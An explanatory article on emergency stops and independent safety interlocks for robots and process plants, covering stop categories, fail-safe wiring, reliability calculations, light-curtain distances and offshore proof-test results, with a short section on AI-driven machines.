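# Emergency stops and independent safety interlocks for AI-driven machines

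## What emergency stops and interlocks are

An emergency stop is a control that a person uses to stop a machine in an emergency. It is usually a red button that, once pressed, stays latched until someone deliberately resets it. An interlock is a device that automatically prevents or ends a dangerous machine state when a set condition arises, such as an open guard or excess pressure. Engineers fit both to robots, vehicles, chemical plants, medical devices and reactors, and normally wire them so that the software running the machine cannot block them.

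A factory robot cell contains most of the parts of an emergency stop and interlock system. In one example, a jointed arm welds brackets inside a wire fence. The fence has a gate for maintenance staff and an opening where a worker loads parts through a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anything crossing it. The controller, a cabinet of electronics outside the fence, runs the arm's program. A technician programs the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld unit that hangs on the controller. The pendant has a red button, and another is beside the loading opening.

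The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards many machine builders follow, sets safety requirements for the whole robot cell as well as for the arm. In its standard for robot cells, ISO (2025) notes that the risk depends on the job, since a small hot metal bolt is harmful to carry but a large box of paper tissues is not.

### The button, the sensor and the gate

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger a stop. The stop function must always be available and must override all the machine's other functions in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. No start command may take effect while the stop is active. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; that must take a separate command.

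Another clause requires designers to arrange the stop so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the machine's arm should not have to wonder whether the arm will drop its load. The designer has to settle that beforehand by choosing how hard the machine brakes and in what order its parts shut down.

A safety sensor, rather than a person, triggers a protective stop. In the cell, this happens when a hand passes through the light curtain. The Danish robot maker Universal Robots calls a protective stop a safeguard stop and compares it with the emergency stop in *Connecting an Emergency Stop Device vs. a Safeguard Protective Device* (2020). The emergency stop cuts power to the joints, applies the brakes and ends the program, and someone must reset the button and restart the arm. The safeguard stop leaves the power on and only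 pauses the program. It may happen in every work cycle, while the emergency stop is only for emergencies. The company warns customers against using the emergency stop button for coffee breaks or shift changes, because each emergency stop wears the brakes. ISO (2025), in its standard for the robot itself, lists a "normal stop" alongside the emergency and protective stops. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions says the normal stop is meant partly to reduce such misuse.

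A machine that resumes by itself after a protective stop can injure someone. In an example from *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. Universal Robots calls for a manual reset wherever a person's whole body can pass the sensor and then go undetected on the far side. It allows an automatic reset where the opening admits only hands and arms.

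The interlock is fitted to the robot cell's gate. ISO's standard on interlocking devices (2024) defines an interlock as a device whose purpose is to prevent hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is not closed. If someone opens the gate while the arm is moving, the interlock produces a stop command, which causes the robot's protective stop. Some gates also stay locked until the danger has ceased, which suits machines that take a while to run down.

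All of these devices are meant to put a machine in a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. For the welding arm, that means standing still with its brakes on and its motors unpowered. But cutting all power is not always safe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation forbids designs in which a power failure makes a machine drop or throw what it is holding. ISO notes that a magnet that clamps a workpiece (a magnetic chuck) may have to stay on through an emergency stop, so the safe state of a cell can require the motors to be off and the magnet on.

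A stop is out-of-band when it acts through a path that the normal control software is not part of and cannot change. The button is wired to dedicated safety terminals, and the circuits behind them cut power to the motors whatever the welding program is doing. This separation is meant to prevent a single software fault from both causing the danger and disabling the stop. OSHA similarly describes limiting devices, which keep a robot within its allotted space, as stopping all motion independently of the control program and the application programs.

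An out-of-band safety path can share a cabinet with the rest of the controls. On Universal Robots' arms, the safety terminals sit inside the same control box as everything else, and an installer assigns additional safety inputs through the teach pendant's settings screen. The path is out-of-band if the running program cannot reach it. A designer has to establish that for each machine rather than infer it from the layout.

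### The fail-safe principle

A working emergency stop circuit carries a continuous signal that permits the machine to run, and pressing the button interrupts that signal. On Universal Robots' safety inputs, for example, the "low" state (no voltage) means stop. The controller therefore responds to a cut cable, a loose plug or a dead power supply as it would to a pressed button, and stops the arm. If pressing the button sent a signal instead, a broken wire would disable the emergency stop, and nobody would know until they needed it.

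The brakes work on the same principle. Springs press them on and electric power holds them off, so a loss of power clamps the joints. The enabling device, a switch that a technician holds while programming the arm from inside the fence, also works this way. According to OSHA, the switch has three positions and permits motion only in the middle one. The arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, since a startled person may do either. During this programming, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, slowly enough for a person to step away.

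This design causes nuisance stops, such as when a corroded connector halts production although nobody is in danger. Most engineers accept them because they prompt the repair of faults that would otherwise go unnoticed and leave the emergency stop disabled.

Fail-safe wiring protects against a lost signal, but does much less against faults that keep the signal on, such as a short circuit that feeds voltage into the wire or a switch contact that has stuck shut. To guard against these faults, safety inputs come in pairs that must agree, so that one stuck channel does not hide a press on the other. Switches can also have what ISO calls direct opening action, in which rigid parts force the contacts apart as the switch moves, without relying on a spring.

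Neither measure helps against a deliberate bridge. Universal Robots ships its arms with short wires, called jumpers, across the unused stop inputs, so that integrators can program and test the arm before the safeguards are in place. A jumper is electrically the same as a working stop button that nobody is pressing, so the controller cannot detect that someone has forgotten to replace it with a real device.

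### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Machine builders sort stops by what happens to the power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes them.

A Category 0 stop removes power immediately, so the motors can no longer help slow the arm. Brakes and friction bring it to rest along an uncontrolled path. Omron uses this category on a Techman robot arm for most faults that the arm detects in its own safety functions, and the operator then has to reboot the system. This makes sense because electronics that have just failed a self-check can't be relied on to control the stop.

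Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. On ABB's IRC5 controller, the servo motors brake the arm and the drive units lose power after about one second, according to an ABB robot manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. Universal Robots and Omron both use category 1 for the emergency stop. A category 1 stop keeps the arm under control while it slows, but it depends on the drives working until power is removed.

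A Category 2 stop is a controlled halt that leaves the power on. When a hand crosses the light curtain, a Universal Robots arm stops and holds its position, ready to resume. According to OSHA, the benefits are that the machine resumes faster and its switching hardware wears less.

Suppliers disagree about when category 2 stops are appropriate. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules them out for any shutdown in response to danger and reserves them for changes of operating mode. Yet Universal Robots and Omron use them for protective stops, which are meant to keep people from harm. Monitoring probably explains the difference. Without it, a category 2 stop leaves a person next to powered motors and relies on the ordinary controller to keep them still. In a monitored standstill, a safety function monitors the joints, and according to OSHA any movement triggers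 an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop. The European Union's regulation similarly requires manufacturers to ensure that, if an operational stop leaves the power on, the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

### Layers of protection

Competent designers do not rely on the emergency stop alone. Under the European Union's regulation, manufacturers must first remove or reduce dangers through design, then add protective measures against those that remain, and only then warn and train users about the rest. OSHA describes a similar three-step method for robots, which places most of the burden on the manufacturer and the integrator (the firm that builds the cell) and the remainder on the employer.

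That is the order in which to choose measures. Process engineers, who run refineries and chemical plants, also think of protection as a series of layers that a developing accident must get through one by one. This model applies reasonably well to a robot cell.

| Layer | Pressurised chemical vessel | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Walls that withstand the highest pressure the reaction can produce | An arm too light and slow to injure anyone |
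| Normal control | Control loops that hold pressure and temperature at their settings | The robot's program, with its ordinary speed and path limits |
| Alarms and operator | A high-pressure alarm, and an operator who closes the feed | A worker who sees trouble and presses the emergency stop |
| Automatic trip | A separate pressure sensor that shuts the feed valve | The gate interlock and the light curtain |
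| Physical containment | A relief valve, and a wall around the vessel to hold spills | The fence, and mechanical end stops on the joints |

The comparison between chemical plants and robot cells is imperfect. In a chemical plant, pressure may climb for minutes, which gives the operator time to act before the automatic trip. A robot arm can cross its cell in about a second, so the light curtain has usually triggered a stop before anyone thinks to press the emergency stop button.

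The emergency stop belongs in the operator's row because it does nothing until a person notices a problem and presses it. But it shares some hardware with the automatic trip. On Universal Robots' arms, the button and the gate switch have separate terminals, but both connect to the same control box and halt the same motors. A defect in the shared hardware could disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Someone who presses the button because the gate interlock has failed may find that the button has failed for the same reason. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system or cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop, and making the emergency stop independent takes some engineering.

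An emergency stop is a backup to a machine's other safeguards, not a substitute for them, so a manufacturer may not leave out a fence because the machine has a stop button. Standards writers have held this position for decades. ISO (1996) told designers to treat the emergency stop as a backup, for instance in case something else fails. The 2015 edition calls it a "complementary protective measure", and the European Union's regulation gives it the same role. People often call the emergency stop the last safeguard, which fairly describes what a bystander can still do when everything else has gone wrong but is misleading as a design principle.

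The European Union exempts machines from needing an emergency stop if one would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the danger. Pressing an emergency stop does not make a machine safe to climb into. ISO states that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. For maintenance, OSHA points employers to lockout, in which workers isolate the machine from its energy sources and secure the isolating switch, typically with a padlock.

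### What an AI-driven machine is

A conventional robot repeats its program, and OSHA notes that its movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay the same. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicitly written rules, is less predictable but copes better with change. "AI-driven" covers at least three arrangements, which differ in what the model outputs.

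In one arrangement, a language model plans tasks by turning an instruction such as "clear the bench" into a list of steps, like "pick up the cup" and "open the drawer". Conventional motion software then works out how the arm should move for each step and applies its usual limits on speed and reach, so the model does not control the motors directly. A bad plan can still do harm, for instance by sending the arm to fetch something from a person's hand.

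In another, the model outputs the movements directly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs commands for the joints or gripper, typically several times a second or faster. Nobody writes the path in advance, so a technician cannot read the program to find out where the arm will go next. Any limit on the arm's motion has to come from a layer beneath the model.

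A model can also control a plant indirectly, by setting values such as reactor temperature or cooling fan speed that conventional control loops then maintain. The danger here is more likely to be a slow drift towards excess heat or pressure than a blow from a moving arm. A person may not notice the drift, so the automatic trip is the most important protection.

The kinds can combine, as when a planning model passes each step to a VLA. In all of them the model replaces all or part of normal control, and the button, gate switch and light curtain can stay as they were. Some manufacturers also want to put learned models into the safeguards. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, David Brandt, chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, the group that includes Universal Robots, says the group is looking at making AI responsible for virtual fences that the robot cannot cross. Brandt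 says this work is moving more cautiously than other uses of AI because safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic.

Relays and switches also fail at random, and engineers rate safety functions by how often those functions fail. But an engineer can list the ways a relay fails and wire the circuit so that most of those failures stop the machine. Nobody can yet make such a list for a neural network that detects people in camera images.

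## From the button to standstill

When a worker at the welding cell presses the button beside the loading opening, the button and its contacts detect the press, a relay or controller evaluates it by reading the contacts, and switches react by cutting power to the motors. Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014) gives a cheaper single-channel circuit for this and a two-channel circuit that can reach the highest reliability grade for machines. The two-channel circuit duplicates the contacts, wires and power switches, so no single fault in them disables the stop.

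### The button and its wires

A surge of current can weld the button's contacts shut. With direct opening action, the force of the worker's hand breaks the weld.

The button must latch whenever its contacts switch. Otherwise a glancing blow could open the circuit and close it again a moment later. Someone must then deliberately release the button where it is, so that a colleague at a distant console cannot restart a machine that still endangers somebody. Every operator's workstation needs a button that is unobstructed and within easy reach. Some plants also want a protective collar around the button to prevent accidental presses. Siemens sells such collars but notes that no functional safety standard explicitly mentions them, so acceptance often depends on the individual assessor.

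Each of the two contacts has its own wire to the evaluation unit. If one wire breaks, only its signal disappears, and the mismatch reveals the fault. In Standard Bots' *Safety*, a manual page for the company's Core robot, the control box compares its inputs in pairs and flags a wiring fault when they differ. The page is less clear about whether the arm also stops. According to one passage, the box treats a pair as "low" (which means stop) if either input loses voltage, but according to another, it flags the fault rather than produce a false emergency stop. An integrator can check this by disconnecting a wire during commissioning.

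A short circuit between the two wires is harder to detect. If a forklift crushes the cable so that the wires touch, nothing happens at first, because both carry the same voltage. But if one contact later fails to open when the button is pressed, voltage from its wire crosses to the other through the short, and the evaluation unit still receives two normal signals. To detect such cross-circuits, the unit typically sends brief test pulses down the two wires at different times. A pulse that arrives on the wrong wire reveals the short.

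Combining devices in one loop can also hide faults. Siemens allows several emergency stop buttons in a single loop even at the highest grade, because it assumes nobody presses two at once. It does not allow a button and a gate switch to share a loop at that grade. An open gate already breaks the loop, so pressing the button changes nothing and a stuck contact in the button goes unnoticed.

### Relays, contactors and safe torque off

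The button is wired to a safety relay, a small unit with duplicated internal logic, or to a safety controller, its programmable equivalent. When the button's contacts open, the relay or controller switches off its outputs. In the classic circuit, these outputs keep two contactors closed, which are heavy-duty switches wired in series in the motor's power supply.

A contactor's main contacts can weld together too. If one contactor welds, the other still cuts the power. Engineers detect the weld with a mirror contact, a small auxiliary contact that cannot close while a main contact is closed. Siemens' *Protective Door with Spring-loaded Interlocking with an S7-1500* (2021) describes a safety controller that switches the contactors off, then waits a set time for confirmation from the auxiliary contacts. If none comes, the controller reports an error and blocks any restart until someone repairs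 the fault.

This check works only when the contactors switch. If a machine runs for weeks without stopping, a weld can stay hidden that long, leaving only the second contactor working. Having two contactors also doesn't protect against stray voltage on the wires that feed their coils, because it could hold both closed. For its highest grade, Siemens therefore requires protection for those wires, such as a separate sheath or cable duct.

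Many robots use a drive function called safe torque off (STO) instead of contactors. A drive feeds its motor through transistors that switch on and off in a timed pattern. STO blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate paths, so the motor cannot produce torque even though the drive is still connected to the mains. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists STO alongside safe stop 1 (SS1) and safe stop 2 (SS2). These three functions correspond to stop categories 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

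If the drive fails to slow the motor during an SS1 stop, something else has to detect the failure. In *Safety application examples*, from the documentation for ABB's AC500-S safety controller, the controller monitors whether the drive has stopped within a preset period.

### Brakes and stopping distance

A robot arm keeps moving after its motors lose power. *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, part of an ABB robot specification, warns that the distance in a category 0 stop varies with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints. Brakes also wear, and a worn brake gives no electrical signal. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle and Time at the Emergency Stop* recommends measuring the arm's coast-down path once a year.

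Manufacturers test stopping performance under conditions from ISO's robot standard. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* describes tests at 33, 66 and 100 percent of maximum speed, payload and reach. One axis moves at a time, and the stop signal arrives when that axis is moving fastest.

ABB's *Product specification* (2020) gives stopping times and angles for the IRB 14050, a small arm, in a category 0 stop at full speed, full reach and full load. Two axes took 0.37 seconds to stop and turned another 23 degrees, while two others took 0.40 seconds and turned 26 degrees. Half a metre from the axis, 23 degrees is an arc of about 20 centimetres, enough to trap a hand that was clear of the arm when someone pressed the button.

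Speed has a large effect on stopping distance. With constant braking, halving the speed halves the braking time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Standard Bots gives worst-case times for its robot of 50 milliseconds to detect an emergency stop and 600 milliseconds to complete it, and a default limit of 0.75 metres per second at the tool. If the arm travelled at that speed for 50 milliseconds and then braked evenly, it would cover about 24 centimetres. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking, it would cover less than 4. (A stop pressed on a tablet or in a browser can take 1,600 milliseconds or more, depending on the network.)

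Stopping time also determines how far a light curtain must be from the danger. Under ISO's rule, the minimum distance is S = K × T + C, where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. For a walking person, K is 1.6 metres per second, so the ABB arm's 0.40-second stop alone would require 64 centimetres. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports delays of 11 milliseconds for a light curtain and up to 50 milliseconds for a safety controller and its inputs. Those delays would add up to about 10 centimetres, so most of the distance comes from the mechanical stop.

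Published stopping times usually assume that everything works. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* says that users who want to allow for a single failure should add 500 milliseconds and assume that each axis keeps moving until it hits its mechanical end stop.

### Reset

After someone releases the button, the evaluation unit checks that the button's contacts have closed again and that the contactors are off. The operator can restart the machine with the separate start button only after both checks pass.

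The start button can also fail, for instance if its contact sticks or someone wedges it down to save time. Siemens requires a monitored start for emergency stops at the highest grade. With a monitored start, the unit responds to a change in the start signal, so a button that is stuck on cannot restart the machine as soon as someone releases the emergency stop.

### How engineers calculate reliability

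All these checks leave some chance of a dangerous failure, a fault that prevents the stop from working when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, measures that chance as PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. It sorts safety functions into performance levels (PL) from a to e. The ranges below come from *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the standard's 2015 edition from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers. Safety integrity levels (SIL) are a parallel scale from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Process plants, where a trip may go years without being needed, generally use a different measure, PFD.

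| Performance level | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The calculation starts with component life. For a part that wears with use, the manufacturer supplies a B10 value, the number of operations after which 10 percent of samples have failed, and the share of those failures that are dangerous. From these an engineer works out the mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTFD:

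MTTFD = B10 ÷ (0.1 × dangerous share × operations per year)

In its guard-door example, Siemens assumes that a door lock has a B10 of 1,000,000 operations, that 20 percent of its failures are dangerous, and that it operates three times a day. Its mean time to dangerous failure is then 1,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 × 1,095), or about 45,662 years. This means that among 45,662 such locks, all within the 20-year lifetime Siemens gives them, about one a year would fail dangerously. ISO caps the value at 100 years for most circuits and 2,500 for the most redundant ones, which keeps designers from relying on good components alone.

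A circuit's redundancy depends on which of five structural categories it belongs to. Categories B and 1 have one channel, and a single fault can disable them. Hauke and colleagues give PL b as the limit for category B and PL c for category 1. Category 2 adds automatic tests and can reach PL d, although a fault between tests can still disable the safety function. In categories 3 and 4, the safety function survives any single fault, and category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

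Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects, for instance through mirror contacts. The last factor is resistance to common-cause failure. Designers score points for measures such as separating the channels or using different technologies in each, and they need at least 65 points.

Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, applied the method to a prototype they built with the Volvo Group. They put both channels on one chip, using two processors of different design that check each other, and injected faults to test the diagnostics. They estimated diagnostic coverage of 96 percent for one channel and 93 percent for the other, 80 points for common-cause resistance, and an MTTFD at the 100-year cap, which together give PL d. However, the 80 points come from a checklist and do not measure how often overheating or a power fault would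 disable both channels.

### A worked example from Siemens

Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, report the company's calculation for an emergency stop with a safety controller and two contactors. They cite it for comparison with a humanoid robot, which has no such contactors because it would fall if it lost power. The calculation assumes a category 4 button and contactors, at least 99 percent diagnostic coverage and at least 65 common-cause points. Ding and colleagues also give the results under IEC 62061, the standard that uses SILs.

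| Subsystem | Hardware | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the ISO total comes to about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures, or one in roughly 15,500 years. Across 10,000 such machines, one stop would fail dangerously about every year and a half. A failure hurts someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone finds the fault. The total is below the range for PL e, the highest grade. About two-thirds of it comes from the electronics and very little from the button.

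The two standards give results that differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors, probably because the calculations assume different amounts of common-cause failure. With two channels and 99 percent coverage, nearly all the remaining failures of the stop come from a single event that disables both contactors. Both calculations use a conventional figure for the share of dangerous failures that are of this kind, 10 percent in Ding and colleagues' IEC calculation and 2 percent in ISO's simplified method.

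The gap is much larger for the door lock. Siemens calculates a PFH of 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ under ISO 13849-1 and 2.50 × 10⁻¹⁰ under IEC 62061, a factor of about 900 for the same part in the same use. Most of the difference comes from ISO's 100-year cap. Siemens derived these figures from component data and assumptions, not from counts of failed stops. A PFH is therefore useful for comparing designs under one standard, but it poorly predicts how many stops will fail in a factory.

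Doosan Robotics publishes a PFH of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ for its robots' emergency stop (PL e), or about one dangerous failure in 4,000 years, and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for their protective stop (PL d), or about one in 640 years. The protective stop has the worse figure although it is the main safeguard and may act many times a day. A customer who connects a light curtain has to add the curtain's PFH to the robot's.

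### What the figures leave out

The calculation normally ends at the contactors. According to Hauke and colleagues, the safety-related parts run from the point where the safety signal arises to the outputs of the devices that switch the power. Motors and similar components count only if the machine is dangerous without power. For example, gravity can pull down an unpowered vertical axis, which may then need an extra brake. The 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ in the Siemens example therefore does not include the chance that the contactors open correctly but worn brakes let the arm keep moving.

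A wrong specification does not affect the PFH either. Suppose the specification for the welding cell omitted the motorised table that turns the brackets. The emergency stop would halt the arm and leave the table turning, as specified, and its PFH would be no worse. ISO 13849-1 handles such errors, along with software faults, through rules for the design process. Hauke and colleagues recommend that someone from outside the project check the specification before design work continues.

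Installation mistakes, such as a forgotten jumper or an unprotected cable, can undo a good design without changing its calculated PFH. Siemens tells users of its example circuits to check the assumptions behind each rating, including how often the parts switch and which faults the designer has ruled out. Standard Bots rates its safety circuits at PL e but leaves the final calculation for the whole installation to the integrator.

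The figures are also too optimistic if a component is used more often than the designer assumed. If the door lock operated 300 times a day instead of three, its MTTFD would fall from 45,662 years to 457, and it would reach a million operations in about nine years. Using the emergency stop to end a shift wears the brakes and adds switching cycles to the contactors.

The calculation also starts only when the button moves. It leaves out the time a worker takes to notice the danger and reach the button, and the chance that nobody presses it.

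## Automatic interlocks: how they trip, how often they fail and how they are bypassed

An automatic interlock removes the least predictable step in an emergency stop, which is a person noticing the danger. But some interlocks go years between demands (occasions when they are needed) and can fail unnoticed in between. Others stop the machine several times a shift, and workers bypass them.

### How the main types work

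A guard switch detects whether a gate or cover is closed. One common type has a metal tongue on the gate that fits into a slot in the switch. When someone opens the gate, the tongue comes out and forces the contacts apart. Other switches detect a magnet or a coded radio tag on the gate.

A light curtain has two posts. One sends infrared beams to the other, which keeps its outputs on as long as every beam arrives. A hand in the opening blocks a beam and switches the outputs off. A failed lamp or a layer of dirt also switches them off.

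An overspeed trip shuts down a turbine or engine before it spins fast enough to break apart. Modern trips measure the shaft's speed electronically. Many older steam turbines instead have a bolt held inside the shaft by a spring. Above a set speed, the bolt moves outwards and strikes a latch, which lets the steam valve snap shut.

A relief valve is just as direct. A spring holds the valve closed until the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring. The valve needs no power, sensor or software, so the control software cannot keep it shut. Its drawback is that it releases the contents, which may be toxic or flammable.

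Chemical plants therefore use automatic trips designed to act before the relief valve opens. A pressure transmitter sends its reading to a logic unit, a safety controller separate from the one that runs the plant. If the pressure passes the limit, the logic unit cuts the current to a small solenoid valve. Compressed air then escapes from the actuator of a large shutdown valve, and a spring closes the valve. A power cut or a burst air line also closes the shutdown valve. The trip works only if the transmitter, the logic unit and the valve all work.

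### How far a light curtain must be from the danger

ISO's distance rule, S = K × T + C, ensures that the machine stops before a person reaches it. Suppose a press comes to rest 0.25 seconds after a hand breaks a beam, and fingertips can get 128 millimetres past the curtain before it detects them. For hands and arms, K is 2,000 millimetres per second, so:

S = 2,000 × 0.25 + 128 = 628 millimetres

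If the result is more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, as long as the new distance is at least 500 millimetres. Here the new distance is 528 millimetres. If the brake wears and the stopping time grows to 0.35 seconds, the required distance rises to 688 millimetres. The curtain is then 160 millimetres too close, even though it has no fault.

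ISO revised the rule in November 2024. The German safety-equipment maker's guide, Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, gives the new formula:

S = K × T + DDS + Z

The two speeds are the same as before. DDS, the reaching distance, replaces C. Z is an allowance for effects such as measurement error, reflections and brakes that lose torque. If the designer of the press set Z at 50 millimetres, the distance would rise from 528 to 578 millimetres. Designers who measure the stopping time have to use the highest of ten measurements, and those who calculate it have to add a tolerance.

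In the 2024 edition, ISO also added requirements for interlocked guards, since a person can open an unlocked gate and reach in while the machine is still slowing down. Reset buttons must now be out of reach of anyone inside the protected space, so that nobody can restart the machine while standing next to it.

The biggest addition is for machines that move towards people. Suppose a mobile robot travelling at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 10 centimetres before the brakes act and another 25 centimetres while braking, and it stops 0.6 seconds after detecting someone. A person walking towards it covers 96 centimetres in that time. The robot has to detect the person at least 1.31 metres away, plus the two allowances.

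Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tried a similar rule on a laboratory robot more than a decade earlier. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a prototype in which two laser scanners near the floor tracked people and stopped the arm when anyone came too close. The prototype had two blind spots that a larger safety distance would not remove. One person could block the scanners' view of another. The tracker also ignored places where it had recorded fixed objects, so if someone moved a conveyor, a person could enter undetected through the space it had occupied.

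The ISO rule also covers only people who walk or reach, not those who run, jump or fall, so someone who trips and falls through the curtain may reach the machine before it stops.

### Hidden failures and proof tests

A shutdown valve on a gas pipe may stand open for years. Its stem can corrode in place during that time without affecting how the plant runs. Engineers call this a hidden failure. Workers notice many of the faults in a gate switch because they use it all day, but a stuck shutdown valve may go unnoticed until the gas has to be shut off.

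Engineers therefore rate rarely needed functions by PFD, the average probability that the function fails when needed, instead of PFH. PFD depends heavily on how often staff run a proof test, in which they trigger the trip on purpose, check that it works and repair any fault they find.

The chance that the valve has failed is therefore close to zero just after a test and grows until the next one. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance after time t is about λ × t, as long as the result is small. Over a test interval τ it rises steadily from zero to λ × τ, and the average is half of that:

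PFD ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

For example, a valve might have a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure every 57 years. With a test every year (8,760 hours), its PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, so it would fail on roughly one demand in 114.

| SIL | PFD | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
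| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The valve falls just inside the range for SIL 2, but the rating applies to the complete safety function, which also includes the transmitter and the logic unit. If their dangerous failure rates are 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, they add about 0.002 and 0.0004. The total is 0.011, which is only SIL 1. Testing all three parts every six months would halve the total and return it to the SIL 2 range.

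If staff postpone the valve's yearly test by six months, its PFD over the 18-month interval rises to 0.013.

Tests can also miss faults. A valve may close on command in a test and still leak, or close too slowly against the full flow of a burst pipe. Suppose the yearly test finds 90 percent of dangerous failures and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The failures the test finds then contribute 0.008 to the PFD, while the 10 percent it misses contribute slightly more, 0.009.

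Engineers can also use PFD to estimate how often the trip will fail to prevent an accident. If the pressure exceeds its limit once in ten years and the whole function has a PFD of 0.011, the trip fails to prevent an overpressure about once in 880 years. If a change in how the plant runs pushed the pressure over the limit every year, the same trip would fail to prevent an overpressure about once in 88 years.

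### What offshore tests have found

Norway has unusually good records of how these devices perform. Oil and gas companies report their periodic tests to the offshore safety regulator, Havtil, which publishes the totals. The 2025 figures below come from Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026). A riser valve closes the pipe that links a platform to the seabed, a blowdown valve releases gas in an emergency, and a downhole valve closes the well below the surface.

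| Device | Tests | Failures | Share of all tests | Average across platforms | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Relief valves | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2% |

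The valves fail far more often than the detectors. This fits the worked example, where the valve accounts for about three-quarters of the total PFD. Moving parts that sit still in salt air and dirty oil are harder to keep working than electronics with built-in self-tests.

The average PFD over a test interval is about half the share of tests that fail, because the test comes at the end of the interval, when a hidden failure is most likely. From 2010 to 2025 the riser valves failed 333 of 23,266 tests, or 1.4 percent, which suggests a PFD of about 0.007. If each valve was tested once a year, its dangerous failure rate would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, close to the 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the example. This is only a rough check, because Havtil does not give the test intervals and some of the failures were leaks rather than valves that stayed open. But it suggests that the calculation is roughly right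 for this kind of valve.

Average failure rates hide large differences between platforms. In 2025, riser valves failed 0.8 percent of all tests, but the average of the platforms' individual failure rates was 1.6 percent. A typical platform carried out only 19 of these tests, so one failure gives it a rate of about 5 percent, and most platforms had none. Over the whole period since 2007, however, 33 of the 70 platforms had failure rates above the industry's norm of 1 percent. The industry raised its norm for blowdown valves from 0.5 to 1 percent in 2016, but the average across platforms has still usually been above it.

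The results also depend on how companies test and what they count as a failure. Companies differ in how far they let a relief valve's opening pressure drift before recording a failure. On mobile rigs, the recorded failure rate of watertight doors rose steeply in 2025 because some rigs had adopted a more accurate way of checking the seals. Those doors had probably been leaking already, but the older tests missed it.

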